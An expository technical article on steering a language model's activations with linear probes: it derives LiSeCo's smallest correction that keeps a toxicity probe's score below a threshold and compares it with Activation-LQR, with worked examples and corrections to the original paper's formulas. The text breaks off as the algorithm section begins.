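# Smallest activation corrections that keep a linear probe's prediction in a safe half-space

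## Background: activations, linear probes and steering

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally, without changing its trained weights. Some steering methods use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations and scores how likely the text is to have an unwanted property, such as toxicity. The user sets a limit on the score. When the score exceeds the limit, the method adds to the activations the shortest vector that brings the score back within it; otherwise it does nothing. Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo) is the best developed method of this kind. It has a mathematical guarantee, which most steering methods lack, and its value depends on what that guarantee covers.

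### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides their operation into five steps. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and replaces each with an ID number, so that "cat" might become 1777. An embedding table turns each ID into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and adds information about the token's position in the text. A stack of layers transforms these vectors one layer at a time. A prediction head converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

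*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small neural network that works on each position separately. Both parts take the running sum as input and add their output to it. The vector after layer 10 is therefore the original embedding plus everything the first ten layers added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, which helps explain why a steering vector added at a middle layer can still affect the output.

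An activation, written x, is this vector at one token position after one layer. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) describes two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation, and Aya-Expanse-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096. A single token passing through the Qwen model produces 28 activations, or about 100,000 numbers. One of those numbers may not mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the model's matrices to match, would not change the model's behaviour. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so Euclidean length is a reasonable first measure of how far an intervention has moved an activation.

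In these models, each token position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The prediction head uses the final activation at that position to produce the next token. LiSeCo intervenes at the last position. If it checked every layer of a 28-layer model during a 100-token reply, it would check 2,800 activations.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to examine image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's output, and training these probes changed only the probes' weights. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the hidden features of an untrained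 network with random weights already cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe can evidently succeed on information that the network has never learned to use.

For a property that a text either has or lacks, the usual choice is a logistic probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

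z = w·x + b, probe score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for every number in x, and b is the constant. The total z is the logit, or log-odds, of the score p, so z = ln(p/(1−p)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, and a logit of about −2.2 to a score of 0.1.

To train the probe, researchers collect labelled texts, run each one through the model and store the activation of its last token at every layer. For each layer, they then choose the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Training needs little data. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on four models, using sets of 400 and 600 social media posts. On the larger set, the best probe for each model ranked a random self-harm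 post above a random other post between 92% and 97% of the time. On the smaller set, the probes typically erred by missing posts that used figurative language and by flagging posts from mental health advocates.

The labels can come from a classifier instead of people. For toxicity and sentiment, LiSeCo fits its probes to ratings from a scorer, an external classifier that rates finished text between 0 and 1. Any systematic mistake in the scorer therefore passes into the probe.

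The choice of token used to train the probe also matters. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* used the last token of the prompt, so its probe measured what the model had computed about its input rather than what it was about to write. LiSeCo trains its probe on the last tokens of existing texts, then applies it partway through sentences the model is still generating. The training procedure does not ensure that these two kinds of activation are similar.

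### A threshold cuts the space in two

The geometry is easiest to see when each activation has only two numbers, x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical. Suppose training has produced w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The points with a score of 0.5 satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. They form a line that crosses the vertical axis at 1.25 and the horizontal axis at about 1.67. The vector w is perpendicular to this line and points up and to the right, towards higher scores.

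Now suppose the user sets a threshold of 0.1, the highest score allowed. The logit of 0.1 is about −2.2, so the boundary moves to the parallel line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.8, nearer the origin. Every point on that line or on the origin's side of it is in the safe half-space. The origin scores 0.007 and is inside it, while the point (1, 1) scores 0.88 and is outside it. A stricter threshold moves the line further down and to the left without changing its slope. With 3,584 numbers instead of two, the boundary is a hyperplane, but the geometry is otherwise the same.

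The boundary is flat because the probe is linear. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares single linear probes with probes that have curved boundaries and with groups of probes at one layer that flag a token if any probe in the group fires. A group of linear probes leaves a smaller permitted region, the overlap of several half-spaces, and finding the nearest point in it is generally harder. With a single half-space, the shortest path back from any activation outside it is parallel to w, and a one-line formula gives its length.

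### The linear representation hypothesis

A probe and a threshold define a half-space whatever labels the probe was trained on. But the half-space corresponds to something like "text that is not toxic" only if the model represents toxicity in a suitably simple way. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that aelement that fails the test is not one of the features it covers.

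The survey's remedy is to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. An experiment on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello shows why the definition of the feature matters. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the stones as "mine" and "yours" raised accuracy to 99% on the same network. Anyone who wants to use LiSeCo therefore has to check whether toxicity is linearly represented in each model and layer they apply it to.

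Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which a linear probe can test, from the model's use of that representation to produce its output. Good probe accuracy is evidence only of formation. To establish use, one has to intervene on the representation and check whether the output changes. LiSeCo needs a feature that a linear probe can recover and that the model uses.

It would also benefit from some stronger properties that Braun lists. Ideally, the same direction holds in every context, distance along it tracks the strength of the feature, and moving along it leaves other features unchanged. Real models fall short of this. For example, Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that when a model's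 answers on a topic change during a conversation, its linear representations of questions on that topic can flip, even if the researchers only replay a scripted conversation. If a toxicity direction behaved like that, a probe fitted on short comments could mark the wrong side as safe.

### Steering with a fixed vector

The standard recipe for steering does not involve a threshold at all. In contrastive activation addition, researchers take the average activation of texts that show a behaviour, subtract the average of texts that show its opposite, and add a multiple of this mean difference v to the model's activations as it runs:

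x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. The added vector does not depend on x, as the formula for linear steering in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes explicit. An activation far inside the safe region therefore gets the same push as one far outside. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues that a constant vector ignores the differences between inputs and may impair the model's performance.

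In the two-dimensional example, a push of length 0.5 directly against w lowers every logit by 2.5. The origin is already safe, so lowering its logit from −5 to −7.5 has no benefit. The logit at (1, 1) falls from 2 to −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38, still well above the threshold of 0.1. A long enough push would bring (1, 1) below the threshold, but it would also move the origin further, and Braun notes that high steering strengths can degrade the text.

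Fixed vectors can also shift behaviour the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), citing earlier work by Tan and colleagues, reports that contrastive activation addition does this on 30–50% of inputs. Braun looked for the cause in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along that vector. Braun's explanation is that a straight direction often approximates the behaviour poorly. If that is right, adjusting the length of the push for each input prevents needless or insufficient force but doesn't correct the direction.

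Several methods make that adjustment. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes two of them. CAST decides for each input whether to intervene, and MERA scales the push according to the activation's distance from a classifier's hyperplane. LiSeCo is closely related to MERA but starts from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within set bounds.

### LiSeCo and the vocabulary of control

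Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso first posted the method in May 2024 in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year. Cheng and Amo Alonso later revised the paper. According to Cheng's publication list, the current version is *LiSeCo: Linear Semantic Control for Language Generation*, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026.

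The revised paper's abstract distinguishes steering, which pushes activations towards a desirable region, from control, which guarantees that they reach a region the user has specified beforehand and moves them by an amount that depends on the current activation. LiSeCo uses the reading from the probe, which Alain and Bengio compare to a thermometer, to set this correction. The guarantee covers only the activations, so experiments are needed to find out how far the finished text follows.

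The derivation of the method uses a handful of terms from control theory, each of which corresponds to a part of the model:

| Term | Meaning in control theory | Counterpart in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The condition of the system at a given moment | The activation x after a given layer |
| Dynamics | The rule that turns one state into the next | The computation of the next layer |
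| Control input | What the controller adds to influence the system | The correction θ, added to the activation |
| Constraint | A condition that the state must meet | A probe score within the allowed range |
| Cost | The quantity the controller keeps as small as possible | The squared length of the corrections, summed over layers |

The network's state changes from layer to layer, much as an aircraft's state changes from second to second, and the sequence of states from the embedding to the last layer forms a trajectory. Each new token starts a new trajectory. The dynamics are fully known, since anyone with the model's weights can compute them, but they are strongly non-linear, and a correction at one layer changes the activations that every later layer receives.

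## From one optimal-control problem to a separate problem at each layer

Because a correction carries over into later layers, the smallest correction that satisfies the probe's constraint at layer 20 may be a shift at layer 12. Cheng and colleagues start from a problem that accounts for this effect, then replace it with a simpler one that ignores it. LiSeCo solves the simpler problem while the model runs.

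### The full problem

Write f_t for the computation in layer t, x_t for the activation it produces and θ_t for the correction added to that activation. With T layers and a threshold p, the problem is:

minimise ‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

subject to

- probe score of (x_t + θ_t) ≤ p at every controlled layer t
- x_{t+1} = f_{t+1}(x_t + θ_t)
- x₀ = the embedding of the prompt

The sum of the corrections' squared lengths is a proxy for text quality, on the assumption that a model whose activations barely change will write much as it did before. The probe condition is a hard constraint, so it must hold even if that requires larger corrections. The equation for x_{t+1} describes the dynamics, which link the corrections across layers. The user chooses which layers to control, and θ_t is zero at the others. The general version also allows a lower limit on the score, so that the score stays within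 a range.

Cheng and colleagues also state the reverse problem, which sets a maximum length for the correction and lowers the probe score as far as that limit allows. They leave testing it to future work.

Even a perfect solution to the full problem would be optimal for only one token, because the objective does not include the rest of the sentence.

### Backward induction and why it is impractical here

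The textbook method for such problems is dynamic programming, which rests on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever has happened so far, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state they start from. One can therefore solve the problem from the end. Let V_t(x) be the smallest total cost from layer t onwards if the activation x arrives there. At the last layer, V_T(x) is just the squared distance from x to the safe half-space. For any earlier controlled layer,

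V_t(x) = the minimum, over all θ that satisfy the probe at layer t, of ‖θ‖² + V_{t+1}(f_{t+1}(x + θ))

Each correction is then judged by its own length and by how much correction it makes necessary at later layers. Working backward to layer 1 gives the best correction at each layer for every activation that layer might receive.

For a transformer, this recursion is impractical after its first step. The function f_{t+1} contains attention and a neural network, so the minimum has no formula, and because the layers are highly non-convex, a numerical search can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. A program also cannot tabulate V_t in advance, because its input has thousands of dimensions. Running a new search for each token would require backpropagating through the remaining layers during every forward pass, which would slow generation considerably.

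One way around this is to learn an approximation of V. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes one such method, RE-Control, which trains a value function on a model's hidden states and follows its gradient during generation. This requires extra computation, and the learned function may be wrong. LiSeCo avoids both problems by not planning ahead.

### What remains after dropping the dynamics

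At each controlled layer, LiSeCo solves a problem of its own:

minimise ‖θ_t‖² subject to probe score of (x_t + θ_t) ≤ p

Here x_t is given, and the solution is a one-line formula that needs no gradients. The optimisation no longer includes the dynamics, so the formula doesn't account for how the new correction will affect later layers. The effects of earlier corrections are still reflected in x_t, because layer t computed it from an activation that LiSeCo may already have corrected.

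Cheng and colleagues call this step a relaxation, though "greedy" would be more exact. In optimisation, relaxing a problem usually means loosening its constraints, so that the solution may break some of the original ones. Here the corrections satisfy the probe's constraint at every controlled layer, and they satisfy the dynamics because the real network computes the activations between corrections. They are therefore a valid solution to the full problem, though smaller corrections may exist.

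The relaxation keeps each layer's constraint but no longer guarantees the smallest total correction. It also doesn't prevent corrections at different layers from working against each other. For example, a shift that satisfies the probe at layer 12 could raise the score at layer 13, where LiSeCo would then have to correct the activation again.

### A two-layer example

Suppose each activation is a single number and the probe sets an upper limit on it. The first layer produces x₁ = 1, and its limit is 1. The second layer produces x₂ = 3·x₁, and its limit is 0.

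| | Correcting each layer in turn | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ before correction | 1 | 1 |
| θ₁ | 0 | −0.9 |
| x₂ before correction | 3 | 0.3 |
| θ₂ | −3 | −0.3 |
| x₂ after correction | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost, θ₁² + θ₂² | 9 | 0.9 |

The layer-by-layer method leaves x₁ unchanged because it is within its limit. The second layer then triples it, and the method has to remove all 3 units at once. Backward induction starts from the second layer, where bringing a positive x₂ down to 0 takes a squared correction of x₂². Since x₂ = 3(1 + θ₁), the total squared correction is θ₁² + 9(1 + θ₁)², which is smallest at θ₁ = −0.9. Both methods meet both limits, but the total for backward induction is a tenth as large.

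How much planning reduces the sum of squared corrections depends on how strongly the second layer amplifies its input. If that layer multiplies by a instead of 3, the sum is a² when each layer is solved separately and a²/(1 + a²) when the corrections are planned together, so planning reduces it by a factor of 1 + a². For a = 1/3 that factor is only about 1.1. For a = 1 it is 2, but the planned corrections are −0.5 and −0.5 instead of a single −1, so their absolute values add up to the same amount. The whole advantage then comes from squaring, which favours two small shifts over one large one.

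A stricter limit can also give the same result as planning. If the first layer's limit were 0.1, the layer-by-layer method would choose −0.9 and then −0.3, which is the planned solution. LiSeCo's published algorithm applies the same score limits at every controlled layer, and finding better limits for each layer would require some knowledge of the dynamics.

### Activation-LQR

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) keep the dynamics but make them manageable by treating each layer as approximately linear. Their method, Activation-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering since 1960. With linear layers and a quadratic cost, the value function stays quadratic at every step of the backward induction. One matrix per layer is enough to describe it, so the intractable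 recursion reduces to matrix arithmetic.

The method needs a target for each layer. For toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues take prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence beginnings with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. They average the activations of prompts rated 0.1 or less and subtract the average for prompts rated 0.8 or more. This mean difference has length μ_t and direction v_t, which points towards benign text. The feature strength of an activation is v_t·x_t, its extent along that direction, and the target is

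β_t = λμ_t

The user sets one number, λ. Multiplying it by μ_t adapts the target to each layer, because activations are much larger in some layers than in others. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the shortest shift that reaches the target runs along v_t. The geometry is the same as in LiSeCo, except that v_t is a mean difference rather than the probe's weights.

Next, they compute the Jacobian A_t of each layer, the matrix that describes how a small change in x_t alters x_{t+1}. They take it at the average benign activation. A backward recursion, known as the Riccati recursion, turns the Jacobians into gains K_t:

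S_T = Q_T

K_t = (S_{t+1} + R_t)⁻¹ S_{t+1} A_t

S_t = Q_t + A_tᵀ S_{t+1} (A_t − K_t)

The matrix S_t describes the value function at layer t. Q_t sets the penalty for missing the target and R_t the penalty for pushing hard, and Skifstad and colleagues tune both by experiment. The recursion runs once, before any text generation. During generation, the method adds to the next layer's output the push

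u_t = (β_t − v_t·x_t) K_t v_t

The bracket is the gap between the target and the feature strength of the current activation. The vector K_t v_t is the same for every token and depends on how the remaining layers will transform the push. Like LiSeCo, Activation-LQR moves each layer's activation along a fixed line by an amount that depends on the input, but planning changes both the line and the distance.

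### A target instead of a constraint

Activation-LQR drops the hard constraint. Its objective penalizes both the remaining error and the size of the push, so the best compromise normally leaves some error. In the example above, suppose the target for x₂ is 0, the penalty on pushing is 1 and the penalty on missing the target is q. With a single push at the second layer, the recursion gives a gain of 3q/(q + 1), which leaves x₂ at 3/(q + 1), or 0.3 for q = 9 and 0.03 for q = 99. Raising q brings x₂ closer to 0 but never exactly to 0, whereas LiSeCo's correction lands exactly on the limit.

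LiSeCo sets a limit, so it also leaves already-safe activations unchanged, whereas Activation-LQR sets a target and pushes every activation that is not exactly on it. If the feature strength exceeds β_t, the bracket becomes negative and the push reverses direction.

In place of LiSeCo's per-layer guarantee, Skifstad and colleagues derive a bound on the tracking error. Let δ_t be the difference between the activation at layer t and the average benign activation there. Then

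‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{t,1}‖ ‖δ₁‖ + the sum over earlier layers i of ‖Φ_{t,i+1}‖ (‖ε_i‖ + ½L_i‖δ_i‖²)

Each Φ is the product of the matrices A − K for the layers in between, and it measures how much of an error remains after those layers. The term ε_i accounts for the fact that running the average activation at layer i through the next layer does not quite produce the next layer's average. L_i measures how nonlinear the layer is. If the controlled layers shrink errors faster than nonlinearity creates them, the bound tightens with depth.

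This is weaker than a guarantee about the deployed method, because the proof concerns a controller that responds to all of δ_t, while the push used in generation responds only to the gap along v_t. The constants L_i are also estimated, using the largest values seen in a sample of runs. With those estimates, the bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. On jailbreak prompts and Japanese inputs, the bound was looser, although the tracking error stayed stable.

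### How linear the layers are

The gains are computed from Jacobians taken at one average activation per layer, so the method depends on other activations having similar Jacobians. To check this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the directions in which each Jacobian produces its largest outputs. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts on a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed the same pattern.

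These figures support a rough approximation, but similarity is lowest in the middle layers, where LiSeCo's probes for toxicity become accurate. The measure also ignores which inputs lead to the shared output directions, so two Jacobians could score 1 and still map the same perturbation to different outputs. The steering results are stronger evidence that the approximation is good enough.

### Results

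For the main toxicity test, each model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in each of five runs, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. Skifstad and colleagues compared Activation-LQR with several published methods and with a simpler controller of their own, Setpoint-PID. Setpoint-PID uses the same targets as Activation-LQR but has no model of the layers and reacts only to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, so it is the most informative comparison for judging the value of planning. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, here Mistral 7B, and lower values suggest more natural writing.

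| Model | Toxic (%): unsteered | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR | Perplexity: unsteered | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 8.95 | 11.68 | 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 8.96 | 375.94 | 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.74 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.30 | 8.17 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8.61 | 8.86 | 8.83 |
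| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 | 7.65 | 6.66 | 7.89 |

With steering, Llama-3-8B produced about six toxic texts in 5,000 (0.12%), down from about 257. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 67.1% with steering and 66.0% without, a difference within the margin of error. The best competing method on that model, a fixed steering vector, reduced toxicity to 0.56% but lowered the MMLU score to 47.8%. On prompts from the Jigsaw comment dataset, the same model's toxicity also fell, from 7.18% to 0.24%. Results were weaker for Qwen-2.5-3B, whose perplexity more than doubled, and for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose toxicity fell only fivefold.

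A second experiment used only highly toxic prompts and varied λ. Planning did not help at mild targets. With λ = 1, Setpoint-PID cut toxic continuations from Llama-3-8B from 39.7% to 2.7%, while Activation-LQR cut them only to 13.2%. At λ = 2, Setpoint-PID produced incoherent, repetitive text, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.69 to 0.19. Activation-LQR reached 1.3% toxicity at λ = 2.5, where the share of distinct word pairs was 0.55. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that a simple controller can reach mild targets without harming the text, and that knowing the dynamics helps only when the target is extreme.

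The score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones. Activation-LQR raised this score from 46.2 to 63.6 for Llama-3-8B, barely ahead of Setpoint-PID at 63.0. For Qwen-2.5-14B, it raised the score from 53.2 to 76.3, compared with 61.5 for Setpoint-PID, but the model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. Steering towards truthful answers on one dataset had evidently reduced the model's general knowledge or its ability to use it.

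Planning also slows generation. On a consumer graphics card, Llama-3-8B produced 34 tokens a second with Activation-LQR and 47 without it, and the stored gains took 2 GB of memory. The Jacobians become a bigger obstacle as activations get larger. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) calculates that one full Jacobian for a 14-billion-parameter video model would fill more than 30 petabytes. Its method therefore plans in a small subspace built from contrasting pairs of prompts.

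### Does the lost optimality matter?

Skifstad and colleagues object that LiSeCo's corrections are reactive and independent of one another, and that the relaxation introduces approximation error and large shifts that degrade performance. They are right that LiSeCo does not anticipate later layers, and the two-layer example shows that this can multiply the total correction. The objection about approximation error fits less well, because LiSeCo uses the true activation at each layer and does not approximate the dynamics. They cite earlier work for the claim about degraded performance and did not run LiSeCo themselves, so their results cannot show whether planning beats it.

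Cheng and colleagues had already defended the relaxation. They argue that no method is sure to find the global optimum anyway, because the layers are so non-convex. They also argue that optimality is not essential, because the cost serves only to keep the model similar to its original self, while the constraint keeps it out of the unsafe region. This is a good answer for the constraint, since a larger total correction does not weaken it. It is less satisfying for text quality, which LiSeCo protects only by limiting the length of the corrections.

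One of LiSeCo's own experiments suggests that unnecessary corrections can degrade a model's output. Cheng and colleagues steered English prompts towards Spanish and varied the set of controlled layers. In Llama-3-8B, correcting all layers instead of only those from layer 8 onwards left the average probability of Spanish output at 0.987 but raised perplexity from 11.0 to 21.5. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 41.8, again with no increase in Spanish output. Gemma-2-2B showed no such rise in perplexity. The early corrections may have done damage as they passed through the later layers, which would fit Skifstad and colleagues' objection. Cheng and colleagues instead suggest that the early layers may still be processing the input's meaning. LiSeCo's remedy is to leave those layers uncorrected, which requires no planning.

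## Deriving the smallest correction

At each controlled layer, LiSeCo uses the shortest vector θ that brings the probe score of x + θ down to the threshold p. Limiting the logit instead of the probability makes the constraint linear, and the derivation then finds the nearest activation that satisfies it.

### From a probability limit to a logit limit

For a logistic probe, the constraint is

1 / (1 + e^(−(w·(x + θ) + b))) ≤ p

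The sigmoid rises whenever its input rises, so a score is at most p exactly when its logit is at most the logit of p. Write c for that limit:

c = ln(p/(1−p))

The constraint becomes w·(x + θ) + b ≤ c. Moving the known quantities to one side gives

w·θ ≤ −g, where g = w·x + b − c

The excess g is the amount by which the current logit is above the limit. If g is zero or negative, the activation is already safe and the shortest correction is θ = 0. The rest of the derivation assumes that g is positive.

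This works for any p strictly between 0 and 1. With p = 0, the limit c is minus infinity, so no finite shift can reach it. Cheng and Amo Alonso state their result for any strictly monotonic function of the weighted sum, including the sigmoid. For a linear regression probe, which has no sigmoid, c is the highest score allowed.

Their formulas leave out the constant b. Some programs handle b by adding an entry to x that always equals 1, with b as its weight. These programs must still exclude b from ‖w‖² in the formula below, because the correction cannot change that entry.

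### The shortest vector runs along w

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |w·θ| ≤ ‖w‖‖θ‖, with equality only if θ is parallel to w. A valid correction lowers the logit by at least g, so

g ≤ |w·θ| ≤ ‖w‖‖θ‖, and therefore ‖θ‖ ≥ g/‖w‖

No valid correction is shorter than g/‖w‖. A correction of exactly that length turns both inequalities into equalities, so it must be parallel to w, point against it and lower the logit by exactly g. Only one vector does all this:

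θ = ((ln(p/(1−p)) − b − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w if the probe score exceeds p

θ = 0 otherwise

Any shift has a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds length without changing the logit, so the shortest correction lies along w. The corrected activation is the orthogonal projection of x onto the safe half-space, so applying the formula a second time changes nothing. The correction shrinks to zero as x approaches the boundary, so it does not jump when a score crosses the threshold.

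Control engineers use the same projection in safety filters for robots. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) applies it to steering a generative path planner. The method starts from a preferred update and finds the nearest update that satisfies one linear safety constraint by adding the shortest sufficient push along the gradient of the safety margin. If the preferred update is zero and the gradient is −w, this is the same calculation as LiSeCo's. However, its constraint controls how fast the safety margin changes, so an unsafe plan recovers over several steps, while LiSeCo moves the activation to the limit in a single step.

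### The same answer from the KKT conditions

Cheng and Amo Alonso prove the result with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. The method attaches a multiplier λ to the constraint and forms the Lagrangian

L(θ, λ) = ‖θ‖² + λ(w·θ + g)

At the optimum, four conditions hold:

- Stationarity: 2θ + λw = 0
- Feasibility: w·θ + g ≤ 0
- Non-negative multiplier: λ ≥ 0
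- Complementary slackness: λ(w·θ + g) = 0

Stationarity gives θ = −(λ/2)w, so the correction lies along w. If λ = 0, then θ = 0, which is feasible only when the activation is already safe. If λ is positive, complementary slackness requires w·θ = −g. Substituting for θ gives λ = 2g/‖w‖², and therefore θ = −(g/‖w‖²)w. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the squared length of the correction grows as the user tightens the limit on the logit.

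The KKT conditions are necessary in general but may not be sufficient. They are sufficient here because the squared length is convex and the constraint on the logit is linear. Cheng and Amo Alonso keep the sigmoid inside the constraint, which describes the same half-space but makes sufficiency harder to see because the sigmoid is not convex.

The theorem in the main text is correct, but its proof in the appendix has two slips. The solution has ν(α) where it should have the inverse, ν⁻¹(α), which for a logistic probe is the logit of the limit. The proof also has the wrong multiplier as positive when the score is below a lower limit.

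### A worked example

Take w = (3, 4) again, now with b = 0, and let x = (1, 0) and p = 0.1.

1. The current logit is 3·1 + 4·0 = 3, which gives a score of 0.953.
2. The limit is c = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.197, so the excess is g ≈ 5.197.
3. The squared length of w is 9 + 16 = 25.
4. The correction is θ ≈ −(5.197/25)·(3, 4) ≈ (−0.624, −0.831), with a length of 5.197/5 ≈ 1.04.

The corrected activation is about (0.376, −0.831). Its logit is 3·0.376 − 4·0.831 ≈ −2.197, so the score is 0.1, as required. Changing only the first number would take a shift of 1.73, and changing only the second would take 1.30. The formula in the appendix mistakenly uses the sigmoid of 0.1 instead of its logit, which would leave the score at 0.63.

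Stricter thresholds need longer corrections, but the length grows slowly:

| Threshold p | Logit limit c | Length of correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 1.52 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 1.98 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 2.44 |

When the threshold is below 0.1, each tenfold reduction lengthens the correction by a little under 0.5, because it lowers the logit limit by about 2.3 and ‖w‖ is 5.

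### A range of allowed scores

If the user also sets a lower limit on the score, the permitted region is the slab between two parallel hyperplanes. An activation can be on the wrong side of only one of them, so the solution uses the same formula with whichever limit the score has broken:

| Probe score of x | Correction θ |
|---|---|
| Above the upper limit | ((c_max − b − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w |
| Below the lower limit | ((c_min − b − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w |
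| Within the range | 0 |

Here c_max and c_min are the logits of the two limits. Suppose the allowed scores range from 0.2 to 0.4, or −1.386 to −0.405 in logits. The activation (1, 0) has a logit of 3, so adding (−0.409, −0.545) lowers its logit to the upper limit. The activation (−1, 0) has a logit of −3, so adding (0.194, 0.258) raises its logit to the lower limit. One probe can therefore raise or lower a property. Setting the lower limit to 0 removes that limit, since every logistic score is above 0.

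If the two limits are equal, the formula sets the score to that value. This means correcting almost every activation, because hardly any already have that score. Cheng and Amo Alonso note that the finished text still won't score exactly that value because of errors in the probe and the arithmetic.

### The lowest score for a given length

In the reverse problem, the limit is on the length of the correction, here r, instead of the score. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a vector of length r can lower the logit by at most r‖w‖, and it does so when it points directly against w:

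θ = −r w/‖w‖

The formula in Cheng and Amo Alonso's appendix is missing a minus sign. For the activation (1, 0) and r = 1, the correct formula gives a shift of (−0.6, −0.8) and a score of 0.12. Without the minus sign, the score would rise to 0.9997.

This solution no longer depends on x, so every activation gets the same push, even if it was already safe. The budget version is therefore a form of fixed-vector steering that uses the probe's direction instead of the mean difference. A user could combine the two rules by moving each unsafe activation by the shorter of r and g/‖w‖. Safe activations would then stay unchanged and no correction would exceed the budget, but an activation far outside the safe half-space would not reach it.

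### The correction as an affine map

When the score exceeds the threshold, θ is a matrix times x plus a constant vector:

θ = Mx + m, with M = −wwᵀ/‖w‖² and m = ((c − b)/‖w‖²) w

Adding Mx to x removes the component of x along w. Adding m then puts back just enough to place the logit at the limit. The matrix M has rank one, meaning that its output always lies along a single line, here the direction of w. In the worked example,

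M = −(1/25) × [9, 12; 12, 16] and m ≈ (−0.264, −0.352)

For x = (1, 0), Mx is (−0.36, −0.48), and adding m gives the correction found earlier. The constant vector in Cheng and Amo Alonso's proposition has ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖², although their proof has the right form. In this example, the error would make m five times too long and move the logit to −11.

They use this form to compare LiSeCo with Linear-AcT, a steering method that rescales and shifts each number in the activation separately so that activations of toxic text resemble those of non-toxic text. They write that LiSeCo has the same affine form, but this is true only in a broad sense. Linear-AcT's matrix is diagonal, while M has non-zero off-diagonal entries whenever w has more than one non-zero weight, and neither method is a special case of the other.

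The connection with LoReFT is closer. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns small edits to a model's activations on the prompt, of the form

θ = Rᵀ(Wx + d − Rx)

where the rows of R are perpendicular and of unit length. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that this is the shortest edit for which R(x + θ) = Wx + d. If R has a single row, w/‖w‖, and the target is the constant (c − b)/‖w‖, with W = 0, the edit equals LiSeCo's correction for an unsafe activation. LoReFT, however, learns its direction and target from examples of the desired output, and it has no threshold below which it leaves the activation alone.

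### The algorithm and its cost

Before generation, the user trains one probe for each controlled layer and sets the limits. For every new token, the program then goes through the layers in order:

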